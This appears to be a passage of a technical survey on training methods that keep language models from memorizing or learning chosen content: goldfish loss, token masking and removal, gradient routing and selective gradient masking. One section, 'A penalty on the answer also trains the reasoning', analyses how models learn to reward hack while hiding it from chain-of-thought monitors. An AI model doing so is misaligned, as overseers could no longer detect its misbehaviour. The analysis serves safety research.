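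A small chance of error on each token compounds over a long passage. If a model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.999, it reproduces 256 tokens exactly 77.4% of the time. If it has not memorized every third token and predicts each of those correctly with probability 0.95, this falls to 1.06%. Over 16 tokens, the chance falls only from 98.4% to 75.3%, so the model can still reproduce short phrases.

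The mask has to be the same every time a passage appears. With a fresh random mask for each copy, the model would eventually train on every token. Hans and colleagues therefore compute the mask from the preceding h tokens using a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input. A news article that appears on many websites then has the same gaps nearly everywhere, even if the headers and advertisements differ. If h is too small, the model may never learn common phrases, so they chose h = 13. With h = 7, for example, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

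In an extreme test, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. A more realistic test used a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data, which included 50 copies of each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages. With k = 3 or 4, the model's continuations of the passages overlapped with the originals about as much as those of a model that had never seen them. With k = 4, 81.4% of the continuations first differed from the original at a masked token, which is good evidence that the mask caused the effect.

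The goldfish loss also reduced memorization in larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters trained without it reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, with overlap scores above 0.95 out of 1. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) masked half the tokens when training models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and exact repetition fell to about the level for text outside the test's training set. Exact repetition rose slightly as the largest model trained, probably because that model had already memorized some of the masked tokens during its original training, and masking does not erase what a model already knows.

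The main drawback is extra computation. With k = 4, a model needs 26.7 billion tokens of text to get a training signal from 20 billion. Given that extra text, it reached nearly the same loss on new text as ordinary training. Hans and colleagues found no systematic loss on standard benchmarks, but they don't guarantee that the method prevents extraction. Searching over many possible continuations recovers more text when k is large. An attacker who already has a passage can also often tell whether the model trained on it. With the better of two tests, the attacker identified well over 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others.

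### Learning to recognize text without learning to write it

The goldfish loss masks tokens regardless of their content. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) instead masks the tokens that a classifier labels as risky. A model that never sees toxic text is bad at recognizing it, which is a problem if the model will be used to moderate content. The paper also tests a stronger version that replaces the missing loss with −log(1 − p), which lowers the probability p of each risky token.

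In one experiment, researchers took a version of OLMo 1B, an open language model, from shortly before the end of its training and trained it on about 4 billion more tokens, 5% of which came from Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. They measured how toxic the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts were, and tested its understanding by training a simple classifier on its internal activity to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions of the method produced models that recognized toxicity better and wrote less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same posts. Training on only the harmless sentences from those posts did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from including the toxic ones.

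The separation was incomplete. As Wang and colleagues added more toxic posts, the masked model's writing became slightly more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training. The stronger version made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.91, compared with 17.14 for masking.

A second experiment used invented authors, so that the model could not already know anything about them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on sentences about these authors while treating the names as risky tokens, then asked it questions about them:

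| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names actively discouraged | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. After fine-tuning with the names masked, the model mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead, although no loss term discouraged the names. Training on all the other tokens probably raised their probabilities and so lowered those of the names. The model clearly learned facts about people it rarely named, but it gave fewer correct answers than after ordinary fine-tuning.

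### Removing knowledge token by token

If the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject, learning from masked tokens is a drawback. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving biology and other subjects. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, which models of this size are too weak to show. They compared two treatments of medical tokens:

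- Masking leaves the token in the text but removes its loss.
- Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Removing the chosen tokens from the example sentence would prevent the model from connecting warfarin with spinach. It would also make the remaining words harder to predict, because part of their context would be missing.

Labelling every token by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to find about 600 medical features inside an existing language model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then used these labels to train a small classifier. It uses the context on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security.

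The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size. With removal, the largest model reached a medical loss that a model trained on unfiltered text could match with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

High loss on medical text is weak evidence by itself that a model lacks medical knowledge, because masking acts directly on that loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exam questions. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, and matched it in other subjects.

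Rathi and Radford found a clearer difference between masking and removal when they fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. They also tested RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of unwanted material. At the largest size, the masked model needed 3 times as much text to recover as the RMU model did, and the removal model needed 13 times as much as the RMU model. The masked model had still been trained with medical tokens in its context, which apparently left it with knowledge that made relearning easier.

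Removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The masked model refused slightly fewer than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford suggest that learning when to refuse only requires a model to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the filtered models were poor at telling two medical fields apart, so developers could not easily set different rules for each.

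### A penalty on the answer also trains the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch bad behaviour such as reward hacking. If training penalizes the reasoning for mentioning a hack, the model may learn to hack without mentioning it. Even if developers take the precaution of showing the grader only the final answer, the penalty still affects the reasoning.

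For a prompt x, suppose the model writes reasoning z and then an answer y, which receives a penalty C(y). If π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, the gradient of the average penalty is

∇E[C(y)] = E[C(y) ∇log π(z|x)] + E[C(y) ∇log π(y|x,z)]

This is the REINFORCE formula applied to the whole text. The term with π(z|x) trains the reasoning tokens, and the term with π(y|x,z) trains the answer tokens. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "one final reward supervises many tokens". The grader has no access to z, but the penalty still depends on z because the reasoning influences the answer.

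Suppose a model always takes a shortcut, and its reasoning discusses the shortcut openly with probability a. After open reasoning, the answer also reveals the shortcut and incurs a penalty of 1 with probability b. After silent reasoning, this happens with probability c. The average penalty is ab + (1 − a)c. If a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 0.1, it is 0.45, and the derivatives are:

| Probability | Value | Full gradient | Without the reasoning term |
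|---|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning, a | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Penalty after open reasoning, b | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty after silent reasoning, c | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The full gradient lowers *a* fastest. The model still takes the shortcut every time, but it learns not to mention the shortcut in its reasoning, because leaving it out makes a revealing answer less likely.

Dropping the reasoning term removes this pressure but gives a biased estimate of the true gradient, with 0 in place of 0.7. The result is not the gradient of any loss. It fails the symmetry test because the entry for b equals a, and so changes with a at rate 1, while the entry for a is always 0. Supervised masking avoids this problem because the masked text is fixed, whereas here the model writes the reasoning, which changes as the model learns.

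In the example, training without the reasoning term can still bring the penalty to zero by lowering b and c, but more slowly. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the average penalty to 0.35 with the full gradient and to 0.40 without the reasoning term. Dropping the term does more harm if the answer simply copies a conclusion from the reasoning, because the model can then avoid the penalty only by reasoning differently, which the remaining gradient does not train it to do.

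Developers would normally keep the ordinary task reward R(y) for all tokens and withhold only the penalty from the reasoning. The update then follows

E[R(y) ∇log π(z|x) + (R(y) − C(y)) ∇log π(y|x,z)]

The task reward still trains the reasoning tokens to solve the task. If that reward favours the shortcut, it also trains them to find it, and only the answer tokens learn to avoid the penalty.

Other researchers give different tokens different rewards, mainly to save computation. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a question needs written reasoning. The model expresses this decision in a single token, which gets a separate training signal from the rest of the response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method called DeCS that finds the shortest stretch of reasoning that reaches the correct answer and penalizes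 only the redundant tokens. These methods aim to shorten the reasoning, whereas withholding a penalty is meant to keep it informative.

### Pressure through shared weights

Training on the answer can change the reasoning even without the reasoning term, because the same weights produce both. Suppose the log-odds of mentioning a shortcut are w + u in the reasoning and w + v in the answer. All three weights start at zero, so the probability of a mention is 50% in each place. To isolate the effect of the shared weight w, suppose also that the reasoning does not influence the answer.

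A penalty on mentions in the answer gives w and v the same gradient and does not change u. When w and v both reach −1, the probability of a mention has fallen to 12% in the answer and 27% in the reasoning. Nearly half of the open reasoning has disappeared, even though no penalty was applied to the reasoning tokens. Shared weights may also explain why the masked model of Wang and colleagues wrote slightly more toxic text as it read more toxic text.

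Masking by token selects which predictions receive a training signal, but not which weights change. Using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer would remove the shared weight in this example. The reasoning term would remain, because the reasoning network would still get credit for leading the other network to an unpenalized answer. Blocking both routes requires using separate weights and withholding the penalty from the reasoning, which adds a second network and biases the gradient.

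### When the grader sees the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Its analysis, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), used a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

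If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, these figures imply that silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each hack. A monitor that searched for such words would have reported an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning was the cause, and that any pressure arriving through the answers was too weak to notice in that setting. A stronger penalty or longer training could give a different result.

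Grading the reasoning does not always have a visible effect. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees that the evidence rules out a huge effect. It argues that the reasoning could still have influenced the grader, too weakly for OpenAI's tests to detect but enough to do serious damage over a whole training run.

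Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' reasoning more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood notes that the company's safety case does not rely much on readable reasoning, but warns that the damage could carry over to later models. Developers sometimes train a new model on an earlier model's reasoning, so the new model could learn to hide its intentions before its own reinforcement learning begins. Withholding a penalty from its reasoning tokens during reinforcement learning would not undo that.

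## Gradient routing and the removal of knowledge from small models

Gradient routing, unlike token masking, controls which weights change. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to let developers decide during training where a network stores a capability. For example, if most of what a language model learns about viruses ends up in a few known neurons, developers can delete those neurons after training.

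### Masks that depend on the example

Gradient routing gives each training example i its own set of the multipliers α in the backward pass:

Dᵢ(v) = Σᵤ αᵢ(v→u) · Dᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

As before, D is the derivative assigned to each value. A multiplier of 0 stops the derivative from passing through a connection. A negative multiplier reverses the derivative, so the example pushes the weights behind that connection towards a higher loss. Routing a group of examples to a region means choosing the multipliers so that those examples change only that region.

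Storing a multiplier for every connection and every example would take too much memory. Cloud and colleagues instead divide the data into a few groups, give each group a mask, and apply the masks only to the outputs of chosen layers. One line of code is enough. It replaces a layer's output h with

m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ sg(h)

where m is the mask and sg is the stop-gradient. The two parts always add up to h, so the forward pass stays the same. Only the first part has a derivative, so the backward pass multiplies the derivative by m. If h = 6 and m = 0.25, the parts are 1.5 and 4.5, and a quarter of the derivative gets through.

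A mask on a neuron's output affects the updates to every earlier weight that acts through that neuron, while a mask on a single weight affects only that weight's update. Masking weights individually amounts to giving each weight its own learning rate for each example. Cloud and colleagues masked outputs, which interferes with training more than masking weights does.

### Why training resembles a game

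Masks on weights are easier to analyse. Let a stand for the ordinary weights and b for the removable ones. Let F be the loss on the examples labelled as forget data, and R the loss on all other examples. If forget examples change only b and the others change both, the updates are

a ← a − η ∂R/∂a
b ← b − η ∂(R + F)/∂b

The ordinary weights descend R, and the removable weights descend R + F. By the symmetry test, these updates can be the gradient of a single loss only if the cross-derivatives match. For an ordinary weight a and a removable weight b, the entry for a changes with b at the rate ∂²R/∂a∂b, while the entry for b changes with a at the rate ∂²R/∂a∂b + ∂²F/∂a∂b. These rates are equal only if ∂²F/∂a∂b is zero, meaning that a does not influence how b affects the forget loss. This is unlikely in a network where both sets of weights contribute to the same output.

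Training therefore resembles a game between two players. Each player controls some of the weights and tries to lower its own loss, which also depends on the other player's weights. The game can settle at a point where neither player can improve by a small move, but it can also cycle or diverge. Even if it settles, the total loss R + F could usually fall further if forget examples were allowed to change a. This is one reason to expect routing to reduce performance somewhat.

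The comparison is only approximate when masks are applied to outputs, because an earlier weight may still receive the part of the forget gradient that arrives through unmasked paths. That part is not necessarily the gradient of any loss.

### Absorption in a model with two weights

Routing needs labels, and a developer who has labels could instead filter the labelled examples out of the training data. The main argument for routing is that it may still work when many labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues call the proposed mechanism absorption, and a model with two weights shows how it could work.

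Suppose a network has an unwanted capability if its output is 1. The output is a + b, where b is the removable weight, and the loss is ½(a + b − 1)². Half of the examples that teach the capability have labels and update only b. The other half update both weights. With plain gradient descent, the average changes are proportional to

for a: ½(1 − a − b)  for b: 1 − a − b

Both weights start at zero, and b grows twice as fast as a, so training ends at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. Deleting b leaves an output of 1/3 and so removes two thirds of the capability, although only half of the examples had labels.

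This works because b also takes part in the predictions on unlabelled examples. As b grows, the error on those examples shrinks, which leaves less for a to learn. Other ways of training the same model give different results:

| Training | Final a | Final b | Output of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, then deleting b | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary training, then deleting b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
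| Filtering out the labelled half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Using b alone on labelled examples and a alone on the rest, then deleting b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Filtering doesn't remove any of the capability here, because the model can learn all of it from the unlabelled half. Using each weight on only one kind of example doesn't remove any of it either, because b never reduces the error that trains a.

The second row shows that deletion would remove half of the capability even without routing, so routing accounts for only the remaining sixth. A wanted skill with no labels would also lose half. The removable part of a real network is usually much smaller. With nine ordinary weights and one removable weight, deletion would remove 10% of the capability after ordinary training and 18% after routing with half the labels. Deleting a small region therefore does little harm to wanted skills, but the region also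 absorbs less of the unwanted capability.

The choice of optimizer matters too, because Adam and AdamW divide each weight's step by an estimate of its gradient's size. In the two-weight model, if every batch contains equal numbers of both kinds of example, the gradient for a is always half the gradient for b. Adam would cancel this difference, so both weights would end at 1/2 and routing would have no effect. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the size from the unmasked gradient.

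### Splitting an encoding of handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of this encoding and 5–9 to the other, and added penalties on large values and on correlations between the halves.

To see what the half for 5–9 contained, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from that half alone, without letting it change the encoding. These are the average errors per pixel:

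| How the encoding was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Routing with penalties produced the intended split. The decoder reconstructed 5–9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Routing without penalties failed because the half for 5–9 was no longer useful even for those digits.

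The last two rows show how hard it is to keep information out of a network. An encoding trained only on 5–9 could still represent 0–4 accurately, presumably because the digits share strokes and curves. Adding a penalty on large values to this filtered training produced most of the separation between the two groups without any routing. Routing adds the ability to reconstruct all ten digits with a single network while still keeping the two groups apart.

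In a harder version, the digits 0–4 could also update the half meant for 5–9. A stronger penalty on that half still produced a partial split, with errors of 0.23 and 0.13. Cloud and colleagues also split the encoding into ten parts, one for each digit. When they applied the method to a 34-layer classifier of photographs, the split was again clear, but accuracy fell significantly. Their brief checks suggested that routing, rather than the penalty, caused the drop.

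### One dimension for California

The next test used a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Such models pass a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and a single entry usually has no clear meaning. Cloud and colleagues tried to give one entry a meaning in advance. Whenever the next token in the training text was "California", they blocked the gradient through every entry except the first in layers 6 to 18.

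After training, Cloud and colleagues ranked all tokens by how closely their output weights aligned with that entry. Several forms of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, with Sacramento close behind. They count this as evidence of absorption because only "California" had been routed. The evidence is suggestive at best, because ordinary language models also tend to give related words similar output weights. Further down, the top 300 include many places with no special link to California, such as Queensland and Kerala, and a few odd tokens such as "villain" and "timeout".

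Changing the entry also steered the model's text. When Cloud and colleagues subtracted 30 from it after layer 10, four of the five sample texts they published mentioned California, while none of the unsteered samples did. The steered text was not very sensible, though. One sample began by calling California's wine industry "the third largest industry in Florida".

### Removing trees from children's stories

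Expand-Route-Ablate uses routing to remove a capability. Cloud and colleagues compared it with other methods on a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about 20% of the total. The procedure has three steps:

1. Expand: add 64 neurons to each of the model's first five layers.
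2. Route: train on all the stories, but on tokens typical of forget stories, reduce or reverse the gradient through the original neurons in those layers.
3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then briefly fine-tune the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

How strongly a token is routed depends on how much more often it occurs in forget stories than in the others. For "tree", the multiplier for the original neurons is −0.75. For "bird", which is common in both sets but more so in forget stories, it is about 0.27, and for very common words it stays near 1.

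In the model with nine ordinary weights and one removable weight, a multiplier of −0.75 would raise the share removed from 18% to 47%. But the same multiplier would go too far in the two-weight model with 80% of the examples labelled, where training would end at a = −2/3 and b = 5/3. The complete network would still output 1, because the removable weight b would offset the negative ordinary weight a. Deleting b would then leave an output of −2/3, instead of the 0 expected from a network that had never learned the capability.

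Cloud and colleagues describe a similar "internal tug of war" between the original and added neurons. They worried that deletion might only bias the model against certain words, leaving its knowledge of the subject in place. However, compared with a model that had never seen forget stories, the routed model was better at predicting the routed tokens in such stories and worse at predicting the other tokens. This is some evidence against the worry, although the team calls it preliminary.

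They varied the share of forget stories that were labelled and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. Whenever some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the forget loss more than any other method, including filtering, even after relearning on 64 forget stories. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) puts the increase before relearning at about 0.5 for Expand-Route-Ablate and 0.3 for filtering with half the labels, and at about 0.25 and 0.15 with a quarter.

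One of the other methods, DEMix plus ablation, gave the model separate blocks of neurons for retain and forget data and used only one block at a time. Deleting the forget block made the model better at forget stories unless every forget story had a label. This matches the last row of the table for the two-weight model. The retain block had trained on all the unlabelled forget stories without the forget block active.

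A control model had the same added neurons and went through the same deletion and repair, but was trained without routing. Deletion barely affected it, so routing must have caused the large effect in the main experiment.

With complete labels, the advantage disappeared. Filtering was the most resistant to relearning. RMU, the scrambling method, raised the forget loss most at first, but relearning reversed most of the increase. After a correction for its general damage to the model, Expand-Route-Ablate resisted relearning about as well as RMU. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

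The general damage grew with the amount of data routed, and it shows in sample stories from models trained on a larger set of 1.6 million stories. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently but treated the tree as a character: "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." The routed model's sentences about the tree were often garbled. Even when a story began without trees, it wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". Part of the rise in its forget loss may therefore reflect damage to its language rather than missing knowledge.

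### Removing virology from a larger model

For a more realistic test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus part of a collection of virology papers. They routed 20 tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The tokens included "virus", "COVID" and "influenza", along with much broader terms such as "DNA", "gene" and "cell". The mask ignored context, so it would route "cell" the same way even in a text about prisons.

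After training, they deleted the 640 neurons. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and tested relearning with 20 steps on two virology papers. These are the changes in loss:

| Test text | Loss before deletion | Change after deletion | Change after repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | 2.596 | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | +1.638 | +0.171 |
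| General text | 2.925 | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The last column supports the method. An increase of 0.182 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average (geometric mean), compared with about 3% less on general text. Leaving out the routed tokens hardly changes the result, so the model lost more than the 20 words.

However, deletion at first harmed general text more than virology. A loss increase of 1.939 cuts the probability of the correct token by about 86%. The 640 neurons therefore contained, or at least supported, much more than virology, and the selective effect appeared only after the repair. The team attributes the initial damage to the sudden change in the model's internal activity, which a little training can correct.

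One reader pointed out that the two kinds of retraining were also unequal, since the repair used 4,096 different passages of general text while the relearning test repeated the same two papers. In response, the team retrained the model on its original mix of data. The loss on general text returned almost to its old level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above its old level. This supports a selective effect, but a smaller one. The virology experiment also has no filtered model or unrouted control, so it cannot show whether routing did better than filtering would have.

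All these results come from small models. Cloud and colleagues also cite a gridworld agent trained with partial oversight as evidence of absorption. Later studies tested absorption in language models with imperfect labels and in reward hacking. Ward and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### The cost of keeping capabilities apart

Cloud and colleagues report that results depend heavily on which tokens are routed, how many neurons they are routed to and how strongly the rest are masked, which makes it hard to balance removal against general performance. In their post about the work, they say this tuning might be too expensive for larger models and that the drop in performance on retain data suggests a flaw in how they applied the method. They also tried Expand-Route-Ablate when fine-tuning an existing model, but it failed. By then a model has probably settled on how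 to represent a subject, and it may be too late to move that knowledge elsewhere.

Some capabilities are also entangled, meaning they rely on the same knowledge. Much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and removing all of it by any method would ruin a model for legitimate biology. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing may offer a better trade-off than filtering, because it could remove narrow abilities and leave the general knowledge in place. The virology experiment did not test this, since it evaluated the model on general web text rather than on neighbouring areas of biology.

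Nardo argues that routing has two further advantages over filtering. With filtering, a developer who wants a model for every combination of four dangerous subjects would have to train 16 models, while a single routed model with four removable regions could cover them all. Developers could also weaken a region gradually and observe how the model's behaviour changes, for instance to check whether knowledge about its own testing affects how it performs on tests. Nardo adds that the removable region must be large enough to hold the knowledge, or some of it will end up elsewhere in the model.

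Critics on the forums where these ideas appeared mostly worried about lost performance. One argued that earlier modular designs never caught on because a single network that shares all its weights performs better. Jack Sanderson, replying to Nardo, expects leading developers to choose between routing and filtering largely on performance, where filtering has the advantage. In the stories experiment, routing harmed retained abilities more as it removed more knowledge. Sanderson also judges from the virology result that routing with partial labels resists relearning much less well than filtering. He thinks routing's main benefit is that it is practical much more often, because labelling part of the data is far easier than finding every dangerous document.

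Another commenter doubted that the knowledge would stay in the removable region. In Expand-Route-Ablate, the gradient from forget data passes through the added neurons into earlier weights, which survive the deletion. These weights may keep features useful for the removed capability, making that capability easier to relearn. The commenter suggested a stop-gradient just before the removable neurons, which would protect the earlier weights but prevent them from adapting to the added neurons on forget data.

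Harmless examples can also be labeled as forget examples by mistake, which would send useful skills to the region that developers intend to delete. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* points out that the existing tests varied how many forget examples lacked a label, but not how many harmless examples had one.

### The selective-modularity agenda

Members of the team later proposed a wider research programme called selective modularity, which aims to separate only the parts of a network that matter for safety and let ordinary training organize the rest. They suggest building, for example, a physics assistant with no knowledge of human society, computer security or its own design. Information about people appears almost everywhere in training text, so filtering it out would leave little to train on. They hope that routing a few central concepts would be enough and that absorption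 would draw related knowledge to the same place.

This depends on when absorption occurs, how strong it is, and whether the competition between retain and forget weights has a stable outcome. The agenda leaves these questions open, and nobody yet knows the answers. Routing single tokens is also too crude for abstract concepts such as honesty. The agenda suggests using a classifier or a sparse autoencoder to choose what to route, but text that involves an abstract concept usually teaches many other things.

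The agenda also addresses the objection that a very capable model could work out missing knowledge from what it reads while in use. It argues that having to do so would make the model less effective at causing harm and easier to monitor, since more of the work would happen in text that people can check.

The team thought two changes to the method looked promising. The first is to mask individual weights instead of neuron outputs, which leaves the updates to earlier layers intact and allows routing through more layers with less damage. The second is to switch off the removable neurons occasionally during training, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. In the two-weight model, switching off weight b would train weight a to perform a wanted skill on its own. But if an unlabelled example of the unwanted capability appeared while b was off, a would learn that capability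 too, because b could not absorb it.

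## Selective gradient masking with imperfectly labelled data

Developers rarely have a complete and correct list of the documents that teach a dangerous subject. Such documents are expensive to find among billions of others, and an otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Automatic classifiers also miss some dangerous documents and flag harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its targets, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

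Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is a version of gradient routing designed for labels like these. It masks the gradients of individual weights instead of neuron outputs, and it switches off the removable weights during part of training. Cloud and colleagues had considered both changes promising.

### How SGTM treats each example

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the forget subject. This part consists of a few neurons and one attention head, a component that lets the model use information from earlier tokens. The treatment of each example then depends on its label:

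| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Normal | Gradients of the ordinary weights set to zero | Removable only |
| Labelled retain | Removable weights set to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero permanently.

SGTM switches off the removable weights only on text confidently labelled as harmless, which trains the ordinary weights to work without them after the deletion. It leaves all the weights on for uncertain examples so that the removable ones can absorb any unwanted capability.

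### Masking weights instead of activations

A small example shows why it matters where the mask goes. Suppose a layer receives x = 1 from an earlier layer. An ordinary neuron computes r = 2x, a removable neuron computes f = x, and the layer's output is

y = r − f

Suppose also that the loss rises with y at a rate of 1. The derivative for x is then 2 − 1 = 1.

The original form of gradient routing puts a stop-gradient on r for forget examples, which changes the derivative for x to −1. Every earlier weight that helped produce x now moves in the wrong direction, including the removable ones that are supposed to learn from the example. The stop-gradient also does not protect the weight that multiplies r on its way to the output. The derivative for that weight is the value of r times the derivative for y, or 2 × 1 = 2, and neither factor passes through the blocked path. The forget example therefore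 changes a weight that will remain after the deletion.

SGTM runs the whole backward pass normally, so the derivative for x is still 1 and the removable weights get their true gradients. It then zeroes the gradients of the ordinary weights before and after r. SGTM does this in every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers and let forget data update the others freely.

Shilov and colleagues compared several variants on the task of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The original form of gradient routing disrupted training so much that its final losses, on biology and on other subjects, roughly matched those of a model trained on filtered data after only 20% of its training. SGTM without masks on the weights that carry neuron and attention outputs forward learned the other subjects better but removed biology less cleanly, and its overall trade-off was worse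 than filtering's. This supports the idea that forget data leaks through these weights. The comparison is less fair to the original method, because every variant used a removable region of the same size, and Cloud and colleagues had found that their results depend heavily on such settings.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first main experiment trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish. Spanish was the forget subject. The removable region consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. With complete labels, all the Spanish stories counted as forget data, a quarter of the English ones as retain data and the rest as unlabelled. The team then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

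Deleting weights can make Spanish words extremely improbable without removing what the model has learned about how they fit together. To correct for this, after the deletion the team trained one extra number per token, which raises or lowers that token's probability in every context, and then measured the loss.

Whenever some labels were missing, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did. The filtered model's Spanish loss dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained in its data, while SGTM's fell slowly as more labels went missing. With 1% of the labels missing, SGTM's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish at all. SGTM also did better than the original form of gradient routing on both languages at every share of missing labels. But its English was worse than the filtered model's. With 1% of the labels missing, the filtered model matched SGTM's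 English loss after about 80% of its training.

### Leakage

To measure how much Spanish ends up in the ordinary weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This told them how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given Spanish loss. They then defined

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match SGTM's Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

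When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM run included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, 0.0067, which means the surviving weights learned about as much from 149 unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model learns from one. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For filtering it is always 1, because the model trains normally on every example the filter misses.

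These figures may be too low. The leakage measurements omit the correction for improbable words, so some of SGTM's high Spanish loss may come from suppressed vocabulary instead of missing knowledge.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend is more impressive because the removable region had the same number of neurons in every model, so its share of each layer shrank from 12.5% to 3.1%. However, the largest model also trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest. Leakage would therefore have fallen about eightfold even if the ordinary weights of both models had learned the equivalent of the same number of Spanish tokens. That absolute number matters if a small, fixed number of examples is enough to teach something dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious examples needed to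 influence a model hardly changes with the model's size.

### Gradient evidence for absorption

If absorption explains these results, unlabelled Spanish should mainly change the removable weights. To test this, the team took a model trained with complete labels, turned off all masking and computed the gradient for individual test stories. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights, |∇θ|/|θ|, to put the small removable region and the much larger ordinary region on the same scale.

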